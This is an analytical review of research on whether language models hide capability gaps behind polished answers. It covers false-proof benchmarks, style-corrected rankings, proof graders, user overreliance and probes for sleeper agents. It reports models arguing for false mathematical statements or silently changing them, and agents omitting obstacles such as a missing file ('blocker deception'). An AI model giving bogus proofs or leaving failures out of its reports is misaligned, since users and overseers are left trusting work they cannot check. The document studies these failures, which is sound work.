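*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The passage is about whether AI can automate AI research, but its reasoning could apply to other sciences too. If training works best where a program can check the answer, models should improve fastest there.

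Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, similarly describes how the evaluation organisation METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its researchers considered none of the tests useful.

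These results show a large difference between the two kinds of task, but a single round of tests can't show that the difference is growing. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it, and estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. One test compares how models and experts rate conceptual arguments in philosophy and AI safety. The models have improved steadily for three years and would match the experts in 2028 if the trend continued. In a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

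Some of Todd's other examples are weaker because they measure approval, which polish can also raise. He cites readers who preferred AI-written prose to that of famous authors, and votes on models' creative writing. Pleasing the reader may be much of the point of fiction, but a chemist can like an explanation that is wrong.

Both sides could be right about the trend, because they measure it differently. According to Newsroom America, METR's original tests found that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every four months. Suppose open-ended tasks follow the same course two years later, which is a delay of six doublings. If models can now complete verifiable tasks that take a person 64 hours, they can complete open-ended tasks that take one hour. Four months later, those lengths would be 128 hours and two hours. The difference would have grown from 63 hours to 126, although the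 delay would still be two years.

There is therefore good evidence that models lag on open-ended work and are improving on at least some of it, but not that the time lag is growing. Todd's examples of progress described here do not include chemistry experiments or clinical decisions, which may take much longer to mark reliably than work in law or philosophy.

### Hidden gaps and untrained gaps

A model may score low on research tasks because developers haven't yet found a good way to train the skill, so a low score doesn't show that tuning has hidden anything.

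To test whether tuning hides a gap or only leaves it in place, researchers could repeat Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison with experts as the raters. A clear rise in the false positive rate after tuning would mean that it had hidden the gap, and a steady rate would mean that it had not. The researchers would need to establish the right answers through further experiments or a much longer review, because the comparison tests the experts' first impressions.

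Closing a gap with a new reward is weaker evidence that the old training hid it. It shows that the model could learn the skill, but the old training may have either hidden the weakness or just neglected it. A hidden weakness may also be neglected because developers are unlikely to train away a weakness that their labellers don't see.

Han and colleagues tested finished models, as did You and colleagues, so the errors they found could have existed before fine-tuning or been introduced by it. The medical agent is a clearer case because Chen and colleagues measured it before and after training. Unsupported claims became almost twice as common, so rewarding right answers made an existing weakness worse.

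## How hidden weaknesses are detected

People who read a model's answers one at a time tend to miss a hidden weakness because the wrong answers look right. Researchers can find it by comparing two measures that should agree, such as how often the model is right and how often people think it is right.

### The same model before and after tuning

The most direct test measures a model just before preference tuning and again just after it:

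1. Both versions answer the same questions, for which a reliable answer key exists.
2. The researchers score every answer against the key.
3. People who can't see the key, and don't know which version wrote an answer, judge whether it is correct.
4. The researchers compare the change in approval with the change in correctness.
5. They also compare the false positive rates, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

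Wen and colleagues used this design and made sure no rater saw the same question twice, since a rater might judge it more accurately the second time. Raters stated how confident they were that an answer was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval. After tuning, raters were more often 100% confident in wrong answers to reading questions. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in 75% ratings, perhaps because raters knew how hard the problems were.

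The test takes about 150 hours of human work in this case. If both versions get the same 100 questions wrong, the margin of error on the change in the false positive rate is about 14 points, so a rise of 24 points would be clear but a rise of 10 could be chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 questions that both versions get wrong. If an expert earns $100 an hour and needs two hours per answer, judging both versions' answers to those questions once would cost about $300,000.

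Developers usually release only the finished model, which leaves outsiders nothing to compare it with. This is a bigger obstacle for them than cost. Even when a developer also publishes the base model, it makes a poor comparison because it continues text instead of answering questions, and raters would mark it down for that. Some open projects publish versions between the base and finished models, but their models are usually weaker than the leading ones.

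The comparison also captures everything that changed between the two versions, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning if the developer mixed it with verifiable rewards. Even a careful comparison can mislead if the model is unusual, like the reading model that could process only a tenth of each story.

### Votes with and without style

Preference leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena publish rankings based on people's votes, and analysts can correct these for style without access to earlier versions of the models. They add style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

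P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · d)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. A regression estimates s_A, s_B and γ together from the votes. It can separate style from strength because each model's answers vary in length and layout.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If A's answers are typically one unit longer and γ is 0.5, subtracting the length effect of 0.5 leaves a difference of −0.09. A would then win only about 48% of votes between answers of equal length, and B would rank above A.

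Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a correction for style in August 2024, with separate terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. *Does style matter?* reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking after the correction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. All four models are now old, but the result showed that style had affected the ranking of models people were choosing between at the time.

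A regression that corrects a preference ranking for style can remove too much. If longer answers win because they contain more useful information, it still treats their advantage as style. It can also miss a lot, because it corrects only for features that someone chose to measure. For example, an invented statistic makes an answer more persuasive without necessarily making it longer, so a correction for length may miss it. The corrected ranking still measures approval, so a model that drops several places may not be wrong more often than its rivals.

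### True and false versions of a problem

If a model is asked to prove a false statement, any proof it presents as complete must be wrong. Graders don't have to find the error, so this kind of test takes far less work than refereeing.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) applied the idea to more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5 Mini used each problem's solution to write a false but plausible version. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then improved the wording and discarded versions that were meaningless or too easy to detect, leaving 501. For example, one original problem is to find every function that satisfies an equation, and the only answer is the function that always equals zero. The altered version is to prove that some other function also satisfies it. A second reviewer checked 100 of the statements and found two that were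 nearly trivial to reject and one that might be true.

GPT-5 did best of the 11 models but still argued for the false statement in 28.5% of cases, compared with 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On problems that called for full proofs, GPT-5's rate was 20.8% when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. Most of the other models showed a similar difference. These models were therefore most likely to offer a bogus proof where their mathematics was weakest, which fits the concern about hidden gaps. The models tested are now old, and the model that judged whether they had solved the originals can make mistakes.

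The test measures deference to the user as well as mathematical skill. Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, argued for the false statements 55.5% of the time. When Petrov and colleagues asked it to disprove the same statements, it tried to in 97.7% of cases. This is good evidence that the request largely determined which side the model took. It doesn't show that the model could have disproved the statements, because the researchers counted failed attempts too.

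Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it lowered its failure rate by 34.4 percentage points. About half of its failures were therefore failures of elicitation, which better prompting removed. Further training had a smaller effect on Qwen3-4B, whose failure rate fell only from 55.5% to 50.9% after training on about 13,000 examples, most of which showed it correcting false statements.

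Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe a harder test from some of the same researchers. It belongs to MathArena, a site that regularly tests new models on mathematics. Since August 2026 its false statements have come from research papers that refute an earlier conjecture or prediction, so mathematicians had reason to find them plausible. A model judge gives each response 0 to 3 points:

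- 0 if the model claims to have proved the false statement
- 1 if it silently changes the statement and proves the new one
- 2 if it admits that it changed the statement or could not prove it
- 3 if it says that the statement is false

A system that always declined would therefore score 66.7%. The table compares the October 2026 results with those of a second MathArena test, in which models answer research questions.

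| Model | Correct answers to research questions | Score on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |
| Always declining | 0% | 66.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon answered slightly more research questions correctly than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored about half as high on false statements. Its score implies that for at least 40% of them, it either claimed a proof or changed the statement without saying so. A developer who looked only at the research-question results would not suspect this. The two open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1, would have scored higher on false statements if they had declined every time.

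The best models have become much better at disclosing their gaps. GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to the August statements and never claimed to have proved one. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said that it could not find a proof in the other 91. It also presented all 13 of its wrong answers to the August research questions as guesses.

Part of the improvement may come from the wording, because MathArena's instruction to try to prove a statement makes it easier for a model to admit failure than a plain instruction to prove it. A model could also earn full marks by calling every statement false, so the score means little without a test on true statements. Neither test compares models before and after preference tuning, so the results can't show whether tuning caused the false proofs.

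### Training data and the goals it should serve

Developers can also look for gaps before training by checking whether the data covers what they want the model to learn. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called GoalCover. The developer states a goal, such as answering medical questions safely, and answers questions about it generated by a model. The model then splits the goal into narrower ones, such as expertise in cardiology. A second model scores every training example from 0 to 1 on how well it supports each narrower goal, and a low average score for a goal indicates a gap in the data.

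To test the tool, the researchers removed content from medical, legal and programming datasets. They deleted examples containing words such as "cardiac" or "coronary", for instance, and scored the remaining data again. They report that scores for the affected goals fell by 25.6% on average, compared with 2.1% for the others. The largest fall came when they removed health bills from a collection of US legislation, which cut the score for healthcare terminology from 0.232 to 0.022. The six individual falls for the affected goals average about 32%, so the researchers presumably calculated the 25.6% average differently.

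These percentages describe the data and do not directly measure how well a model performs. The test is also fairly easy, since a scorer that reads the examples should detect when most of those about one topic are missing. The medical dataset's scores from before the researchers removed anything are more useful. It scored only 0.068 for cardiology and 0.048 for drug information, so a developer planning a clinical assistant would know to look for more data on both topics.

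In a separate experiment, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained a model, Qwen-3-14B, to summarise financial reports. Its summaries scored 4.12 out of 5 when it trained on the 4,375 examples that best matched the goal, compared with 3.77 when it trained on the full set of 9,216. GPT-5 both scored the summaries and supplied the reward during training, so some of the improvement may reflect more polished writing rather than greater skill.

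A data audit finds topics missing from the tuning data but may miss mistakes in how labellers judged the answers. A dataset with thousands of cardiology comparisons would look excellent even if every cardiologist who labelled it had overlooked the same error. An audit can also raise a false alarm when the tuning data leaves out a topic that the model learned in pretraining.

### Answering and declining

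Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or no answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason why models state falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. They recommend changing how the main existing tests are scored, because adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place.

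One solution is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Declining scores zero, and the expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. If t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. At 80%, it is 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

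The penalty can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, one model answers all of them and gets 60 right. Another answers 60, gets 54 right and declines the other 40.

| | Answers everything | Declines 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 |
| Wrong | 40 | 6 |
| Score without a penalty | 60 | 54 |
| Score with t = 0.75 | −60 | 36 |

First Proof's October scoring similarly penalised bad proofs. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it should be much higher for drug doses than for ideas that a proof checker will test anyway.

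Developers can build the same incentive into training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for models that state their confidence with each answer. A right answer earns one point, and every answer loses the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence and −0.01 if it stated 10%.

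A model could avoid the penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, but it would score exactly zero. If it instead gives an answer that has probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected score is p − p(1 − p), or p². An honest attempt therefore scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

These methods need an answer key, and a test should also state the penalty. Otherwise a model that answers everything may only be following instructions. The methods also work better if a model can identify its likely errors. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models write 16 responses to each false statement and rate their confidence in each response. Choosing the response with the lowest rating reduced the rate of false proofs by 6.4 points for one model and made little or no difference for the other.

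### Automatic graders and human experts

Many tests use a model to mark answers because experts cost too much. If the grading model marks a polished but wrong proof as correct, the test will miss the weakness.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error to lower the score by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. No model tested reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53.

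The marking scheme and correct solution helped most models, but three smaller ones did worse with them overall. Sometimes a grader gave credit for claims it had rejected when it had only the problem and the solution being graded. The table shows three solutions that the experts gave no points. Each average covers 16 attempts.

| Grader | Average grade without the aids | Average grade with the aids |
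|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 5.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.75 | 5.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.69 | 7.00 |

Without the aids, Kimi K2.5 flagged the basic construction as misunderstood and one of the solution's main claims as false. With them, it described the construction as viable and awarded full marks every time. In both conditions, GPT-5 Mini identified the opening definition as wrong, but with the marking scheme it still gave partial credit for steps that depended on that definition.

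Ospanov and colleagues picked these cases because the differences were among the largest, so they aren't typical. Across all 48 solutions, Kimi K2.5's average error rose only from 1.88 to 2.23 points. The error probably rose because a marking scheme divides a proof into separate items, and a weak grader looks for the expected theorem under each item without checking whether the earlier steps support it. If a developer used such a grader for rubric rewards, a model could earn points by naming the right theorems in a broken proof.

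The paper reports that larger models don't have this problem, but one of its examples suggests otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 5.25 points to a solution that deserved none, because it penalised the faulty definition but gave full marks for the steps built on it.

Repeating the grading didn't help, since Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed on most solutions. The researchers reduced the model's average overmarking from 1.38 points to 0.34 by having it argue for each possible grade in turn and then judge which argument was soundest.

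*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models of early 2026 with four smaller open ones. The models had to accept or reject olympiad proofs that experts had already graded. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected) ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

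The smaller models were only slightly more likely to reject a correct proof, but they accepted wrong ones about 13 percentage points more often. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning as if it were valid, and sometimes they supplied a missing argument themselves without marking the proof down. They were also up to about 25% less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

The smaller models could find most of the errors with better prompts. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repairs. Naik and colleagues then combined 12 calls to the same model, most of them checking for different kinds of error, and accepted a proof only if at least eight approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the leading models. But stricter prompts can also lower accuracy. One that required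 step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 points because the model rejected too many correct proofs.

Even a grader that is right 88% of the time can be misleading on tasks where a model is weak. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs and only 10 are correct. A grader that accepts 88% of correct proofs and 12% of wrong ones will accept about 9 correct proofs and 11 wrong ones, so most of the accepted proofs are wrong. If 90 of the 100 proofs were correct, almost all the accepted ones would be correct. Automatic grading is therefore least reliable on tasks the model usually fails, which is where a hidden gap is most likely.

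### Planted and accidental deception

The remaining method examines the model's internal signals instead of its answers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these signals to estimate whether the model is doing something wrong. In the version that Wen and colleagues adapted, researchers record the signals when the model says it is a helpful AI and when it says it is not. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the signals for a new answer lie along it.

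Earlier researchers had tested this on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears. The probe ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues then tried it on the programming model from their human study. They replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and tried many settings, but the best result was not much better than guessing.

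The sleeper agent had learned two distinct ways of behaving, and its internal signals probably reflect which one is active. The tuned programming model did not have two such modes. It had learned to write programs that pass simple tests, and it may have no internal signal for a probe to find when a program is wrong. This was a single small model, and a different probe might do better, but success at finding planted deception is weak evidence that a method will find errors that training has made convincing by accident.

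A model that could solve a problem but doesn't try gets the same low score as one that can't, so a test that measures only correctness may suggest a capability gap where there is none.

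## Whether polished answers lead users to overestimate competence

Wen and colleagues paid their raters extra for correct verdicts, and the raters still approved most of the tuned reading models' wrong answers. Ordinary users have no such incentive and often know less about the subject. They can believe a particular wrong answer, misjudge how often the model is right, or assume a model that succeeds at one task will succeed at another.

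Misjudging how often a model is right is easy to confuse with failing to tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. One user gives every answer a 70% chance of being right. This user knows the model's accuracy exactly but can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. A second user gives each right answer a 95% chance and each wrong one 85%. This user doubts the wrong answers more, but expects about 92 right answers instead of 70. A user who avoids both errors on history questions could still make a third by trusting the model just as much on drug interactions.

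### What readers believe about an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the first two errors in experiments with 301 people. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from models that are now old: GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 for participants who saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o for those who saw trivia questions.

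The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Answers from | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
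|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (multiple choice) | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 (multiple choice) | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (trivia) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it, and readers did only slightly better than guessing.

To measure the second error, Steyvers and colleagues grouped the estimates by size and compared each group's average estimate with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. For example, if 60 estimates average 90% and 60% of those answers are right, the difference is 30 points. If another 40 estimates average 50% and 45% of those answers are right, the difference is 5 points. The overall error is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5, or 20 points. For people judging GPT-3.5, it was about 29 points.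 On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from people overestimating the models.

Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the full range of the models' confidence, so an unusually large share were hard for the models, and accuracy was only 50% to 63%. A reader who knew roughly how accurate these models usually were would therefore have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so much worse than the models at identifying the doubtful answers.

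In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 0.54 on the same measure with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

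Readers did respond to expressions of doubt. The experiment had paired confident and doubtful wording with answers regardless of the model's internal confidence, so the researchers could pick out the cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" next to an answer the model had given a low probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. This only simulates a system whose wording always matches its confidence, because nobody used one. People who read hedged answers every day might learn to ignore the hedges.

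The matched wording also didn't help participants choose better answers themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person can find a better one, which outside an experiment they might do by asking a pharmacist.

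In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied confident wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted models to answer academic questions with a phrase that expressed certainty or doubt. When the models used a phrase of near-total certainty, GPT-4o was wrong about 15% of the time and a small Llama model was wrong 49% of the time.

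For each language except Mandarin, 45 people who also spoke English saw difficult geography questions with the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. They relied on the most confident wording 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but participants gave Japanese hedges less weight, so the extra hedging did little to prevent overreliance.

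Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often someone would rely on a confident wrong answer. For GPT-4o this gives 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%, in English and about 12% in Japanese. Nobody observed this directly, because participants never saw the rest of the answer, which might have made them suspicious. Relying on an answer that is right 89% of the time can also be sensible if looking it up takes effort. The Llama results are more worrying, because those models were about as accurate when they sounded certain as when they hedged.

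### From one success to the next task

Users can't test a model on everything, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from moral philosophy to arithmetic.

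Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted that they would do so more often after a wrong answer (46% of cases) than after a right one (32%). People were evidently willing to lower their opinion of a model, but only once they recognised that an answer was wrong.

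Some of the generalisations failed badly. After Llama 2 correctly tracked which football player was in which position in one puzzle, people expected it to solve an almost identical one, but it got that one wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues show that such errors can make a stronger model worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. Users of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

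To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's results. If b is the belief that the model will be right, a question scores

b if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong

They divided the total by the highest possible score. A larger α means a larger penalty for misplaced trust. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a threshold of 99% gives an α of 99.

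| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the evidence for ranking GPT-4 last is thin. At the 99% threshold, the score roughly measures how much people doubted, on average, the answers that turned out wrong. People would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%, and each score comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is safer to conclude that people would have trusted the wrong answers of strong and weak models about equally.

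BERT's predictions used only the two questions and whether the first answer was right, so the third error doesn't depend on polish. It probably reflects how people judge one another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports that people also treat success at tasks that are hard for humans as strong evidence of an AI's overall performance. Such success would be a poor guide in the sciences, where models do much better on olympiad questions than on research problems.

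Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Vafa and colleagues with current models. In the nearest recent work, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) controlled which errors people saw. The 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Someone indifferent to risk should bid $0.50 times the expected chance of success, so each average bid implies an expected success rate.

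| Successes seen | Average bid | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 7 of 10 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 of 10 | $0.21 | 42% |

The participants didn't overestimate the tool. They bid less than its record justified, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted their own prompts. They also lowered their bids after errors. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was only about a cent, which could be chance. Anyone can see whether a diagram matches the sketch, while a patient or a chemist often can't check an answer so easily.

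### When explanations make little difference

Other experiments have found that the kind of explanation barely affects people's confidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people without special expertise saw factual claims that an AI had judged true or false. They could accept the verdict or say that it needed more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage showing how certain the AI was. All three groups could open the two documents the AI had used.

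The groups had similar confidence in their decisions and similar trust in the AI. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, with no significant difference between groups. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The dataset mattered more. Confidence matched accuracy better on census data than on data about students.

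Explanations can also be informative. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that people who saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question were better at predicting its answer to a modified version when they could also read its explanation. When models made the predictions instead, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. But a user might correctly predict that a model will repeat an answer without recognising that the answer is wrong.

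These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies asked about different things. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely the model was to be right, whereas Warren and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their own decision, which could be to do more research. Someone who doubted a verdict could therefore be very confident in deciding to check it.

The participants also had different information to rely on. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, most had little beyond the model's text, so its length and tone influenced them a lot. In the fact-checking study, the documents were one click away, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues note that only 10–28% of people checked in earlier studies, where they had to follow a link to another site. Explanations still reduced checking in the fact-checking study.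 In the group without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. An explanation may therefore do harm by making a check seem unnecessary, even when it doesn't make people feel more certain.

Supporting documents don't fully prevent overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which used older models, people who checked claims with retrieved passages were more confident in both their right and their wrong judgements than those who had only an AI's explanation.

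Specialists should do better than lay users because they can compare an answer with what they already know, but these studies offer only a weak test of this. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions and split them at a self-rating of 50%. With GPT-3.5, those who rated themselves higher scored 0.600 at telling right answers from wrong ones and the others scored 0.579. There was no good evidence of a real difference, and the two groups' calibration errors were almost identical. Participants who rated their own knowledge highly were not specialists, so the result is better evidence about self-assessment than about expertise. It does suggest that amateurs who feel well informed have little extra protection against misjudging answers.

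### How much comes from preference tuning

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the overconfident text. One is preference tuning, which teaches models to write the long, convincing explanations that people prefer. The other is that a model chooses an answer first and then produces whatever text best fits it, much as people justify choices they have already made. The second could happen without preference tuning, and the experiments can't separate the two because they included no untuned models.

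The evidence about models' internal confidence is better. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report became a standard reference for the finding that a base model's confidence matches its accuracy well and that further training weakens the match. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test whether this still holds for six newer open models. The table shows the larger model from each of three families.

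| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error in points, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 → 24.5 |

Training made all six models more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by about 16 points across the six. About 13 of those points appeared even when the researchers gave the tuned model plain text, as they would a base model. The other 3 came from the chat format, which marks which text is the user's and which is the model's.

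The researchers then showed models a question with a proposed answer, presented as either the model's own or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. A user who wants a more honest assessment can therefore try pasting the answer into a new conversation as if the user had suggested it.

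These results show that some part of the later training damages calibration, but they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The finished models had also learned from demonstrations, and some had trained on automatically checked answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite some studies that attribute the damage to reward models favouring confident answers, and others that attribute it to imitation and model-written training data. The experiments described earlier gave mixed results too. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise hedged answers, but when Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model against a strong reward model, its stated confidence hardly changed.

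Users don't normally see a model's internal confidence. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, that confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right, and the main loss of information came when the models put their answers into words. Preference tuning could cause that loss, damage the internal confidence, or do both. The third error can occur without either, since people overgeneralise from correct answers even when the wording is plain.

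Asking a model in advance whether it can do a task is of limited help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most were better than chance at predicting which ones. Newer models can be more candid about their limits, as GPT-6 Astra was in the MathArena tests. These studies did not test whether such candour helps users judge a model's competence more accurately.

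### Finished work that leaves out a failure

As models take on longer tasks, a user may see only the finished product and have to infer whether the work went well. Suppose someone asks an agent to combine the results of three clinical trials, and the file for one trial is missing. If the agent combines only the other two and doesn't say so, every sentence in its report may be accurate, but the user will believe the conclusion rests on all three.

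In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two of its tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". However, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests.

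Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models could therefore often report an obstacle but didn't do so by default, so this is at least partly a failure of elicitation. That does little to help users who don't know what to ask for, because an answer that leaves out an obstacle gives them no reason to doubt it.

OpenAI's results don't show that preference tuning caused the omissions. Labellers who prefer a complete-looking report could encourage them, but so could an automatic reward that gives credit for finishing a task and none for explaining why it was impossible.
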